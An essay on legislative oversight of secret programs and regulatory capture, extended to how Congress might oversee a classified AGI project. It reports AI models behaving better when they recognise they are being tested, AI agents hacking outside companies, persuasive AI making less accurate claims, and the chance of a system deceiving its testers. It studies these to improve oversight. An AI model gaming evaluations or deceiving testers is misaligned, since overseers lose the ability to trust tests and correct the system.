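In *Who watches the watchers?*, Loch Johnson (2018), a political scientist who worked for Senator Church in 1975, sorts overseers into four types. Ostriches would rather not know what the agencies do. Cheerleaders know but support the agencies without question. Lemon suckers dislike almost everything the agencies do. Guardians support good work and criticize bad work, and Johnson wants more of them.

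Johnson considers ostriches and cheerleaders the most common types. In *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975* (2008), he goes further and says that most overseers have been cheerleaders, who think their job is mainly to explain the value of intelligence and fund it generously. These are the judgments of a well-informed participant who helped design the system. They support the claim that many overseers become champions, but he doesn't attribute the behavior to secrecy alone. He also says that fund-raising keeps legislators busy and that they worry prior knowledge of a failed operation could ruin their careers.

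Johnson writes that ostriches and cheerleaders sometimes capture the committees, meaning that members friendly to the agencies take control. This can happen without any action by an agency, so Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture.

Before 1975 most overseers chose not to look closely at the intelligence agencies. According to the Cato Institute, only the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee, with one or two senior staff, monitored the CIA. In 1956 the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating a joint committee on intelligence like the one on atomic energy. Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few senators whom the CIA briefed, said in the debate that the agency was willing to talk but that he was reluctant to ask about things he would rather not know.

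Saltonstall's reluctance is a problem for any theory that secrecy leads directly to capture. The CIA had little need to conceal things from legislators who didn't ask, or to win over those who already trusted it. In the same years, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was pushing its own secretive agency to do more, so secrecy alone can't explain why the CIA's overseers were so passive and the Joint Committee so active. Unlike spying, atomic energy offered members benefits such as reactors, laboratories and construction jobs in their home states.

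### Oversight after a shock

Johnson's "shock theory" describes how passive overseers become active. A scandal or failure draws sustained press coverage, and Congress responds with an investigation and sometimes a new law. It then watches the agencies closely for a while to prevent a repeat. Eventually its members turn to other subjects, and oversight weakens until the next shock. In the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s, for example, officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to help Nicaraguan rebels. Afterward, Congress passed a law in 1989 giving the CIA an independent inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service.

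The theory fits the interrogation study well, since the committee began asking harder questions only after the press reported on the videotapes. It fits the Snowden disclosures less well. As Slick notes, Johnson acknowledges that months of front-page stories produced only a modest response from legislators. It is also hard to show that press coverage causes oversight, because a serious scandal would attract both reporters and investigators even if neither influenced the other.

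A shock occurs only if someone outside the committee finds out about a problem. Bob Graham, the former Senate committee chairman, told Grossman and Simon that intelligence is "a black box", and contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital whose problems *Washington Post* reporters had exposed. If a secret program never leaks, its overseers may remain ostriches or cheerleaders indefinitely.

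Individual overseers can also change. Edward Boland, the House committee's first chairman, began as a cheerleader who wanted to shield the agencies from intrusive questions. He gradually became a guardian, then a lemon sucker who sponsored a ban on spending for covert operations in Central America. If contact with the agencies tended to win members over, he should have become more supportive of them. But his case is memorable partly because it is unusual, and he was a Democrat opposing a Republican president's war.

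### The dispute over Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has been arguing about since 2023, provides a more recent comparison. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. These include their messages to and from Americans, and critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for those.

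In December 2023 the House Judiciary Committee voted 35 to 2 to approve a bill with a broad warrant requirement. The same week, the Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a rival bill without one. The House rejected the broad requirement in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie. Both committees oversaw the program and could receive classified briefings on it, so access to secrets can't by itself explain their disagreement. Their members had different interests, and probably different views, from the start.

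The House passed a three-year renewal of the law by 235 to 191 on April 29, 2026, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but the Senate did not accept it. The next day Congress passed a 45-day extension instead, which the House approved by 261 to 111, Michigan Public (2026) reported. On June 11, the day before that extension expired, 19 Republicans and 199 Democrats blocked another House bill to continue the program. In its statement *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026), Free Press, an advocacy group critical of the law, linked the vote to concern about the Trump administration's treatment of privacy and dissent.

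Many Democrats had changed sides since April 2024, when Biden was president and Democrats voted 147 to 59 to renew the law. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 vote was on final passage, while the June 2026 vote was procedural, and parties tend to stick together on procedural votes. Still, the switch looks more like party loyalty than capture. The best test would be whether the Intelligence Committee's Democrats switched with their party or kept siding with the agencies.

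Wyden was still on the Senate committee in 2026, and more than twenty years there had not made him a champion of the agencies. During that year's debate he circulated a letter claiming that officials had abused the program under a "secret interpretation" of the law, much as he had warned about phone records in 2011. He got further this time. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that senators obtained a declassification deal before the House voted, and that Wyden's letter called for the release of a surveillance court opinion within 15 days.

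## Would the overseers of a classified AGI project be more exposed?

As of December 2026, the US government had not publicly confirmed a classified project to build AGI, so most claims about how legislators would oversee one rest on analogy with nuclear weapons and spy agencies. Direct evidence exists on some narrower points, such as how well AI persuades people and how much outsiders know about the leading AI companies. This evidence suggests that overseers would be better informed than critics of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ever were, as long as those companies keep working partly in public. The overseers could lose most of that advantage if the government moved the companies' work into a secret project.

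A secret project might already exist. The government would struggle to hide one that was far ahead of the AI companies, because the project would need so many chips, so much electricity and so many well-known researchers that suppliers and former colleagues would notice. The government could more easily hide a small project, or a contract that gave an intelligence agency a company's unreleased model.

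### From a proposal to a task force

The best-known forecast of such a project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its chapter "The Project", he predicted that the government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no private company could protect AGI from foreign spies, and that an elected government should control it rather than the head of a startup. He expected the companies to keep a role, perhaps through a joint venture with the government, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

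In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, similarly asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, although she finds the nuclear analogy useful where it draws attention to how much power a single person can hold.

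Congress has not created a classified AGI project. In late October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still urging the government to take the companies over. The nearest existing program is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. But it is a public effort, led by the Energy Department, to use AI in scientific research.

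On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean anyone had built a system smarter than people. The Force coordinates policy and does not build AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times lists the vice president and the defense secretary among its members. It also says the Force's charter raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents.

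The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government should do about them. It adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around February 12, 2027. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models.

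It isn't obvious which committee oversees the Force. Clayton answers to the two intelligence committees in his main job, but Congress didn't create the Force, and presidents often resist letting White House staff testify. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorization.

The Pentagon has been publishing less about its AI work. It renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned the website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in late November that the site named only two officials, fewer than earlier versions. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence. A source told Vincent that several senior jobs were empty, so some of the gaps may reflect a disorganized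 transition rather than a decision to hide information. Either way, an outsider who wants to complain about Maven has a harder time finding out who is responsible for it.

The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 both promotes AI and tightens oversight. ExecutiveGov reports that it would significantly increase funding for intelligence agencies to use the most advanced AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and expand the NSA's AI Security Center. The bill also contains the ban on concealing financial information, which followed the David Rush case. This combination is weak evidence of capture, since an uncaptured committee that thought spies needed better AI would write much the same bill. But the committee's members will later have to judge a program they asked for, as the Joint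 Committee did with its reactors.

Clayton has described a similar mixture as the government's policy. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said the government had promoted aviation and aviation safety at the same time and would do the same with AI. Aviation is an awkward example. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American agency that comes closest to proven capture, though it mainly controlled fares and routes rather than safety. In 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator.

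### A system that its builders can't fully explain

Secrecy normally separates people who understand a program from people who don't. An engineer with a clearance can explain why a spy satellite's sensor fails in the cold, even if he is allowed to tell only a few senators. But the engineers who build a large AI model may not know why it gave a particular answer, because they train it on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Researchers can so far interpret only parts of the trained model.

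Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, describes a combination of two problems in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Classification keeps the public from seeing what an agency does with AI, and the agency itself can't see how the AI works because it is so complex. Deeks fears that legislators, courts and even the agency's own lawyers will struggle to tell whether the government is using AI lawfully and competently. Her book is mainly about military and intelligence agencies that use AI, but an agency building AGI would have both problems.

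AI systems are known to be hard to explain, but it is less clear that this would make overseers more favorable to them. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a regulator who can't follow an argument accepts it anyway because he doesn't want to look less able than his peers. If the engineers admit that they don't understand the system either, a senator has little reason to be embarrassed and may become more cautious. The danger of capture is greater if the managers sound more certain than their engineers are.

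Overseers can test a system without understanding it, as a driver can test brakes. But testing works less well if the system behaves differently during tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that AI models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they did.

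Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is sound if faulty systems can recognize tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of systems have a serious fault, sound systems always pass a test, and faulty ones pass one time in five. After a pass, the chance of a fault falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If a faulty system instead recognizes half of its tests and always behaves well in those, but still passes the others one time in five, it will pass 60 percent of the time overall. A pass then lowers the chance of a fault only to about 20 percent. The committee could therefore pay for the test itself, receive an honest report and still learn much less than it thought.

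The many people who use a public model every day partly make up for this, because they try things that no tester planned. A classified model might have a few thousand users, who could report faults only through channels the agency controls.

### Advice from people who work for the developers

A committee that wants a second opinion needs someone who understands the newest systems and doesn't depend on the people who build them, and such experts are scarce. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that roughly 70 percent of people who finished AI doctorates in 2020 took jobs in industry, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Companies also pay for much academic research, and universities can rarely afford to train the largest models. Even outside testers usually need a company's permission to see its models before release.

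The Joint Committee had a similar problem, since most people who understood nuclear weapons worked for the AEC or its contractors. Even on civilian reactors, outside experts did not challenge the agency effectively until the early 1970s.

People who work for an AI developer don't necessarily champion it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 that urged the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). A committee could probably find a skeptical engineer among them. But if their work were classified, the committee could hear from them only if they had kept their clearances, and the project's managers would have a lot of influence over that.

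People also move between AI investors and government. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Kwak's work suggests that such a background could make the industry's view of AI seem natural to him. It also gives him knowledge that few officials have, and his résumé doesn't show which matters more. The evidence that career background affects overseers is modest and comes from banking.

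### What legislators already struggle to learn

Legislators depend on the executive branch for information about its use of AI even without an AGI project. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter in which Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing. They cited press reports that Trump had asked a chatbot how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They also mentioned that the American military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, a near miss that they said could have started a war with China.

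Raskin and Garcia learned of these events because reporters had found out about them, so fire-alarm oversight was working to some extent. But as members of the minority party, they could only ask for the briefing, not compel it. If officials had kept the near miss secret, neither man would have known to ask about it.

The executive can also cut off information it already provides. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* reproduces a news report, based on two unnamed people, that legislators and their staffs twice stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of the director of national intelligence. The interruptions lasted only days and followed American military action in Iran in June 2025 and the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The director's team had accused legislators of leaking. The same office now leads the Super Intelligence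 Force, and a committee that feared another interruption might go easier on it. It might equally become angry, as Goldwater did over the Nicaraguan harbors.

### The race to be first

Clayton has already made the argument that supporters of an AGI project would probably make to Congress. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He added that being first would help the country deal with AI's other dangers. On CNBC, he called AI "a national security issue" and rejected a pause.

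If a committee accepts this argument, it can count almost any evidence in the project's favor. It can take a successful test as a sign that the project works, and a failed one as a sign that the country is behind and must spend more. The Joint Committee went from passive to enthusiastic just after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, so a similar shock from China might affect Congress the same way. But this analogy rests on one case, and that committee's chairman already favored a large arsenal.

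Legislators might be more careful with AGI than with most weapons. In the earlier example about blame, a legislator had little to fear from approving a useless secret weapon, because the public would probably never find out. But many people, including some who build AI, think AGI could cause a disaster, which would be much harder to hide than a satellite that takes poor photographs.

In that example, the legislator protected himself by approving any secret, urgent program with more than a 2 percent chance of being needed. Suppose instead that approving an unneeded AGI project does enough damage to bring him as much blame as blocking a needed one, and that the chance of discovery is 50 percent. By the same formula, approval is safer for him only if the project has more than a 33 percent chance of being needed. These numbers are also invented, but they show that national-security framing pushes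 legislators toward approval mainly when they fear losing the race more than they fear the technology.

Voters seem to fear AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. About four in five, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin advocates stronger rules, and poll answers don't always affect votes. But he ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against Republicans in the November 2026 elections.

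This weakens one of the main reasons for expecting neglect. Zegart argued that legislators ignore intelligence because voters do. Questioning an AGI project might win a legislator votes, if the public knew the project existed and the legislator was allowed to mention it.

### Faster than the committee's calendar

Congress reviews most secret programs once a year. The president normally sends it a budget about eight months before the fiscal year begins, and officials start preparing the request well before that. A year-old request may still be accurate for a satellite that takes ten years to build, but one for an AI project could describe systems that the staff have already replaced.

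Some forecasts leave almost no time for ordinary oversight. According to Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, some experts said in November 2026 that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, might arrive as soon as 2027. They worried that AI could speed up research on AI itself. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation took more than five years from its approval to the release of the summary. If the important decisions about AI were made within a few months, an investigation that long would finish too late to affect them.

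A committee can be slow without being captured, but rapid progress would make capture more likely. Staff who couldn't keep up would have to rely more on the managers' summaries, and a committee that heard about decisions only after the project had made them would tend to defend them. Forecasts of superintelligence are also very uncertain. If progress slowed, a committee with a permanent technical staff could catch up, and Congress can support a larger staff, as it did for the Joint Committee, which had about twenty employees.

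### Briefings written by a persuasive machine

An agency building advanced AI would probably use it to write budget documents and prepare witnesses. No earlier secret program had a product that could help officials draft their arguments for funding.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how 19 AI models persuade, using conversations about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 members of the public in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims. Training them to persuade, or instructing them to use more information, made them more persuasive but tended to make their claims less accurate. This resembles information capture, because the reader gets more claims than he can check, and some are false.

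The researchers did not test legislators or their staff. A Senate staff member has read hundreds of budget requests and expects each one to be exaggerated. He also sees the project's managers every year and can punish them if they mislead him, while a participant in an experiment will probably never use the same AI again. But participants could look up the AI's claims, at least after the experiment, whereas a staff member can't check a classified claim online. So there is good evidence that AI can persuade ordinary people, but it applies to congressional committees only by analogy.

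AI could also help the overseers. A committee with a dozen budget staff could use it to search a two-thousand-page document for contradictions, or to compare this year's request with the last ten. The staff would need a model on a classified network to do this with secret documents. If the project supplied that model, they would be relying on the project's model to help find the project's faults. A rival company's model would be safer, if the government could still buy one.

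### What outsiders know about AI, and what they knew about the bomb

The AEC controlled almost everything in its field. Under the 1946 Act, the government owned the material for bombs and the plants that made it, so a skeptical senator had no private bomb maker to consult. The "restricted data" rules covered information about nuclear weapons even if a private scientist had worked it out on his own.

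AI has developed in almost the opposite way. Private companies built the leading models and sell access to them, researchers have published many of the basic methods, and anyone can download and study some fairly capable models. If an agency told a committee that its secret system could break into any network, the committee's staff could judge whether the claim was surprising by comparing it with what public systems can do, though they might not be able to disprove it.

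The companies also compete, so they have a reason to point out one another's failures, as the barge lines did with the railroads. But their interests sometimes align. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI's abilities, the heads of several competing companies endorsed it within days, according to Townhall. Companies that hope for a share of the same government contract may also keep quiet about one another's failures.

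The public has also learned of serious failures. Townhall reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act without a person directing each step, hacked outside companies. People call this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. The open letter from AI companies' employees came after the incident.

No legislator needed a clearance to find out about the incident. Afterward, AI companies signed a White House accord that, according to Townhall, would let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The accord is voluntary, and a company could still limit what the evaluators see. But if everyone knows that evaluators are at work, a missing evaluation will look suspicious.

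The table compares three situations. Its last column is a guess about what a government would do if it treated AGI as it once treated the atomic bomb.

| | Atomic energy in 1947 | AI in late 2026 | AI in a fully classified project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the leading work | The AEC and its contractors | Competing companies | The government and its partner companies |
| What outsiders can study | Wartime science the government had released | Published research and public models | Older research and models |
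| Who can test the systems | The AEC, its contractors and the military | Users, researchers and outside evaluators | Evaluators with clearances |
| Risk for an employee who speaks out | Prison | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Prison |

The comparison already somewhat overstates how open AI development is today. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for months, and Townhall notes that unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Outsiders therefore know much less about the most advanced AI than about AI in general, though they still know far more than the public did about nuclear weapons in 1947.

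### If the government brought in the companies

A classified project could leave this public knowledge largely intact. If an agency bought a company's model and used it secretly, outside researchers could still study the public version, and only the agency's use of the model would be hidden. The overseers would then be in much the same position as with Maven, which Palantir, a private company, built for the military.

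Aschenbrenner's version would change much more. Once the leading researchers had moved to a secure site, the people best able to criticize the project would be working for it and could no longer discuss their work in public. Competing companies would become partners and share responsibility for the results. These changes would co-opt most of the project's likely critics without persuading them, and leave committees with fewer independent experts just as the systems became more dangerous.

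Public knowledge of AI would remain available but go out of date. A physicist in 1955 could still learn a good deal about fission from papers published before the war, because the basic science had changed slowly. An AI researcher shut out of the leading laboratories for two years might know very little about their newest systems. He could still study foreign companies' work and free public models, though these might lag well behind.

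Outsiders could still raise the alarm about some problems. If a secret system broke into an outside company, the company could report the attack without knowing who was responsible. It would be easier to hide an accident that harmed only the project, or a discovery that the system had deceived its testers. In those cases, legislators would depend on the project's managers, or an employee willing to take the legal risk, to tell them.

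The government would have some good reasons for secrecy. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China can steal the trained models of American companies, and a secure site would make theft harder. Secrecy might also prevent criminals from learning how to use a dangerous system. But guarding a model requires much less secrecy than hiding the project's budget, safety tests and accidents. A committee could support guarding the model and oppose hiding the rest, if its members keep the two separate.

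The agencies that enforce the law might not be much of a check either. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will organize criminal and civil cases that involve AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It will also advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force may still prosecute a company that breaks the law, but it is also instructed to help the industry grow.

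Party politics may do more to keep Congress skeptical. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, so from January 2027 they will choose the chairs of the committees that oversee a Republican president's agencies. If party loyalty guides those chairs, they will have good reason to question any AGI project that Trump starts. That protection would last only while different parties held Congress and the White House, and it would be weaker if leading Democrats had secretly approved the project from the start.

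## What does capture theory recommend when the public cannot look?

Carpenter and Moss complain that people misdiagnose capture and then choose the wrong remedy, often demanding that the government abandon the whole policy. Critics of an oversight committee could make the same mistake. If contractors' money has won its members over, limits on donations and on later jobs with contractors might help. If the members hear only from the program's managers, they need other sources of information. If they have come to think like the managers, they need people around them who disagree.

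In an open program, publicity helps with all of these problems. Reporters can trace a donation, a rival company can dispute a test result, and a professor with no ties to the managers can call the project foolish. The overseers of a secret program have to get the same help from people with clearances, or from facts the government can safely release.

### Making a secret shallower

Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* describes secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. It is shallow when the public knows what kind of information officials are withholding. Americans know that their government has spy satellites, for example, but not exactly what the satellites can see.

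A shallower secret makes information capture harder. A list of tests would help a committee even without the results, as the earlier example of the missing report suggested. A foreign spy could learn something from a public list, but the committee would get most of the benefit from a classified one. Neither list would reduce capture through donations or friendships.

### Adding a third party

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) start from a dilemma. Officials and companies that deal with each other year after year can learn to cooperate, which often works better than fighting over every rule. But familiarity also makes the officials easier to capture or bribe. Agencies can rotate officials or limit their discretion, but both make cooperation harder.

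Their answer, first published in 1991, is "tripartism". The government keeps the long relationship and adds a public interest group to it. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue or prosecute.

They explain the effect of capture with a game, which also applies to a committee and a program's managers. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

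| | Committee trusts the managers | Committee cracks down |
|---|---|---|
| Managers are honest | Managers 4, committee 4 | Managers 0, committee 5 |
| Managers hide a failure | Managers 5, committee 0 | Managers 2, committee 2 |

Let α be the weight the committee gives to the managers' score and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own. If the managers hide a failure, the committee gets 5α by letting it pass and 2 by cracking down, so it tolerates concealment when α is above 0.4. But a committee with no sympathy for the managers (α = 0) would gain by cracking down on honest managers too. In a single encounter, the committee prefers to leave honest managers alone only when 5(1 − α) is less than 4, which means α is above 0.2.

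With these numbers, the public does best if the committee gives the managers' interests between 20 and 40 percent of the weight. Ayres and Braithwaite call such sympathy "efficient capture". Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call it capture, because the public gains from it.

A third party makes harmful capture more difficult. If ten groups can each punish concealment, the managers have to win over all ten as well as the committee, but gain no more from concealment than before. Some activists also can't be bought. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner.

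The managers might still win over a group's leader. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the group's members to replace him, or on a rival group to take his place, but the members must first know what deals he has made. A leader with a clearance couldn't tell them. The executive branch could also take away his clearance, and his right to sue would be less useful because judges often defer to the government on national security. He would also join the same circle of cleared people as the overseers, where the pressures Kwak describes could affect him too.

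The United States has tried weaker versions of this idea. Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint cleared outside lawyers to raise privacy objections in important cases, but the court chooses them and they can't appeal on their own. Another example is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which criticized the phone records program but lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

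The third party can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could monitor the quality of cars, and flour millers the price of wheat. For a secret satellite, the best critic might be a manager who wants the same money for another secret program. He already has a clearance, the right expertise, and the same kind of motive as the barge lines that complained about the railroads. But two managers could agree to leave each other alone, and neither is likely to argue that both programs are unnecessary.

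Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical, and the studies they cite are mixed. Joseph Rees studied workplaces where committees of workers and managers handled safety. The two sides usually agreed quickly on practical solutions, but managers sometimes dominated in serious disputes. John Scholz found that safety enforcement was less effective in states where workers filed more complaints, although poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the proposal underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. In a model by Laffont and Tirole, watchdog groups can challenge a regulator who identifies with the industry at a hearing, whose value depends partly on how effective the watchdogs are.

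### Dividing what the overseers know

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because a regulator who doesn't know what the others have found can't tell how much his silence is worth.

Suppose a secret bomber has a weak engine and a faulty radar, and a separate report describes each flaw. Hiding both reports is worth 100 to the managers. Hiding one is worth only 30 if the other comes out, because Congress will then cut most of the budget anyway. An overseer earns 20 for each report he reveals, and every dollar's worth of favors costs the managers two dollars. These numbers are also invented.

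A single overseer who has both reports can demand favors worth 50 for hiding them. He would earn only 40 by revealing them, so he hides them. If one overseer has the engine report and another has the radar report, the engine overseer doesn't know whether his colleague will reveal the radar report. To be sure the managers will accept his demand, he must keep its cost to them to 30 or less, so he can get favors worth at most 15. He does better by revealing his report for 20, and so does his colleague.

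This works only if overseers limit themselves to demands that the managers are sure to accept, a condition that Laffont and Martimort also attach to their result. A bolder overseer might ask for more. The protection also disappears if the two overseers share what they know and bargain together.

The overseers may have good reasons to share information, though. Sturtevant's staff found duplication because they could see every agency's budget. If the engine and the radar each work alone but fail together, two overseers who each see only one of them could report honestly and still miss the problem. Separation therefore helps against economic capture but can make information capture worse. It does little about cultural capture, since both overseers might admire the same managers.

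Each overseer's power also matters. A program's managers need the support of every overseer if any one of them can stop it, but they need only one supporter if any overseer can keep it alive. The satellite that Senator Rockefeller opposed had such supporters among the appropriators.

Congress could also have one committee approve programs and another investigate them afterwards. The investigators would then have no approval of their own to defend, unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when reactors it had approved developed problems.

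Separation has other drawbacks. Two staffs may ask for the same documents. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that adding a second regulator reduces both efficiency and the firm's gains from its private information. Leaks also become more likely as more people have access. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with twenty people and 33 percent with forty. Both papers are theoretical, so they provide no evidence about how real committees would behave.

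### Publicity after a delay

Colaresi's *Democracy Declassified* (2014) describes a "secrecy dilemma". Secrecy can be useful, but once someone has the power to hide information from a rival, citizens can't monitor that information either. Colaresi argues that democracies can keep secrets and still have oversight that deters abuse and reassures the public. One way is to open the records later, when they are less useful to an enemy.

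The earlier example of the legislator who hides evidence shows why the length of the delay matters. In the secret program, silence was worth up to 45 to him and honesty 26, with a one in ten chance that someone would expose him and a penalty of 60 if they did. Suppose the records will now open on a fixed date and are certain to expose him if nobody has done so before. Let w be the weight he gives to a penalty on that date compared with one today. Honesty is then worth

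26 + 0.9 × 60 × w

Honesty is worth more than 45 if w is above about 0.35. If he has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving politics and no longer caring, the records have to open within nine years to keep w that high. The executive branch automatically declassifies records after 25 years, with exceptions. By then w would be about 0.07 and honesty would be worth only about 30, so he would still hide the evidence.

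Delayed publicity also makes legislators more careful about approving programs that officials present as urgent. In the earlier example about blame, opening the records after nine years would raise the threshold for approving a secret, urgent program from 2 percent to about 8 percent, still below the 17 percent that would have served the public best.

Members might respond by writing less down. To prevent this, Congress could require a committee to record its reasons for approving any major program, including what the program should cost and when the enemy is likely to have a similar weapon. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, notes that giving public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. Reasons that stay sealed for eight years might have some of the same effects.

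A release date doesn't help a committee that never saw the bad report, though it might worry the managers who hid it. It also won't do much to deter a member who sincerely believes in the program. The government could also keep embarrassing records closed by claiming they are still sensitive.

Colaresi looks for evidence in public support, military spending and success abroad. Those outcomes can show whether oversight is compatible with a strong defense, but they don't show whether it makes committees less friendly to the programs they oversee. Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes in a note on the book that politicians and citizens in all democracies commonly show little interest in covert operations. That lack of interest would limit how much embarrassment old records can cause.

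### Appointing a critic

Countering cultural capture requires disagreement within the oversight committee. The committee could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the other members are inclined to do. In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

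Real dissenters seem to work better than appointed ones. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers reported in 2001 that someone who truly disagreed stimulated more original thinking than a devil's advocate, even when the group knew the devil's advocate believed what he was saying. The following year, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported from an experiment with employees and managers that real disagreement did more than an appointed critic to stop groups from looking mainly for evidence that supported their views.

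These were short experiments, and none involved a classified program. A critic who objected to everything for six years might become easy to ignore. Still, the results suggest that party leaders would do more good by giving a real skeptic, such as Ron Wyden, a seat on the committee than by asking a supporter to pretend to be a skeptic.

Independent technical staff can disagree with a program's managers on matters that legislators can't judge. From the early 1970s until 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 the office published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist with access to classified information, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote to guide policy. The office refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper.

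Independent advice didn't settle the debate over missile defense, which Congress kept funding, but it gave legislators an assessment that the program's managers didn't control. Oversight committees need staff who are independent as well as numerous. The Joint Committee had a large staff, but its director, William Borden, was keener on the hydrogen bomb than most of the AEC's commissioners were.

### Companies, local governments and allies

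Deeks (2020) argues in *Secrecy Surrogates* that some useful checks on secret programs come from outside the federal government. Her "secrecy surrogates" are technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. Companies run the networks that foreign hackers attack, states run elections, and allies have intelligence that the United States lacks. Federal officials need the surrogates' help, so they have to share some secrets and persuade the surrogates that a plan makes sense, and the surrogates can object without leaking anything.

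A company can compare the government's account of a cyberattack with its own records, and companies sometimes go to court over what the government keeps secret. Allies can reject American judgments. When the Trump administration spent more than a year urging them to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their phone networks, several resisted. Deeks found few public examples of state and local governments challenging secret federal work on elections or hacking, although some had challenged counterterrorism programs.

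Surrogates help most against information capture, because they know things the program's managers can't hide from them. But the executive branch can ignore them. Before the Iraq war, German intelligence told the CIA that it could not verify an informant's claims about mobile weapons laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the United Nations anyway. A surrogate can help a committee only if the committee hears from it, and Deeks proposes more contact between surrogates and Congress.

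She also admits that surrogates have their own aims, have incomplete information and might leak. Her conclusions are tentative because so little of the evidence is public.
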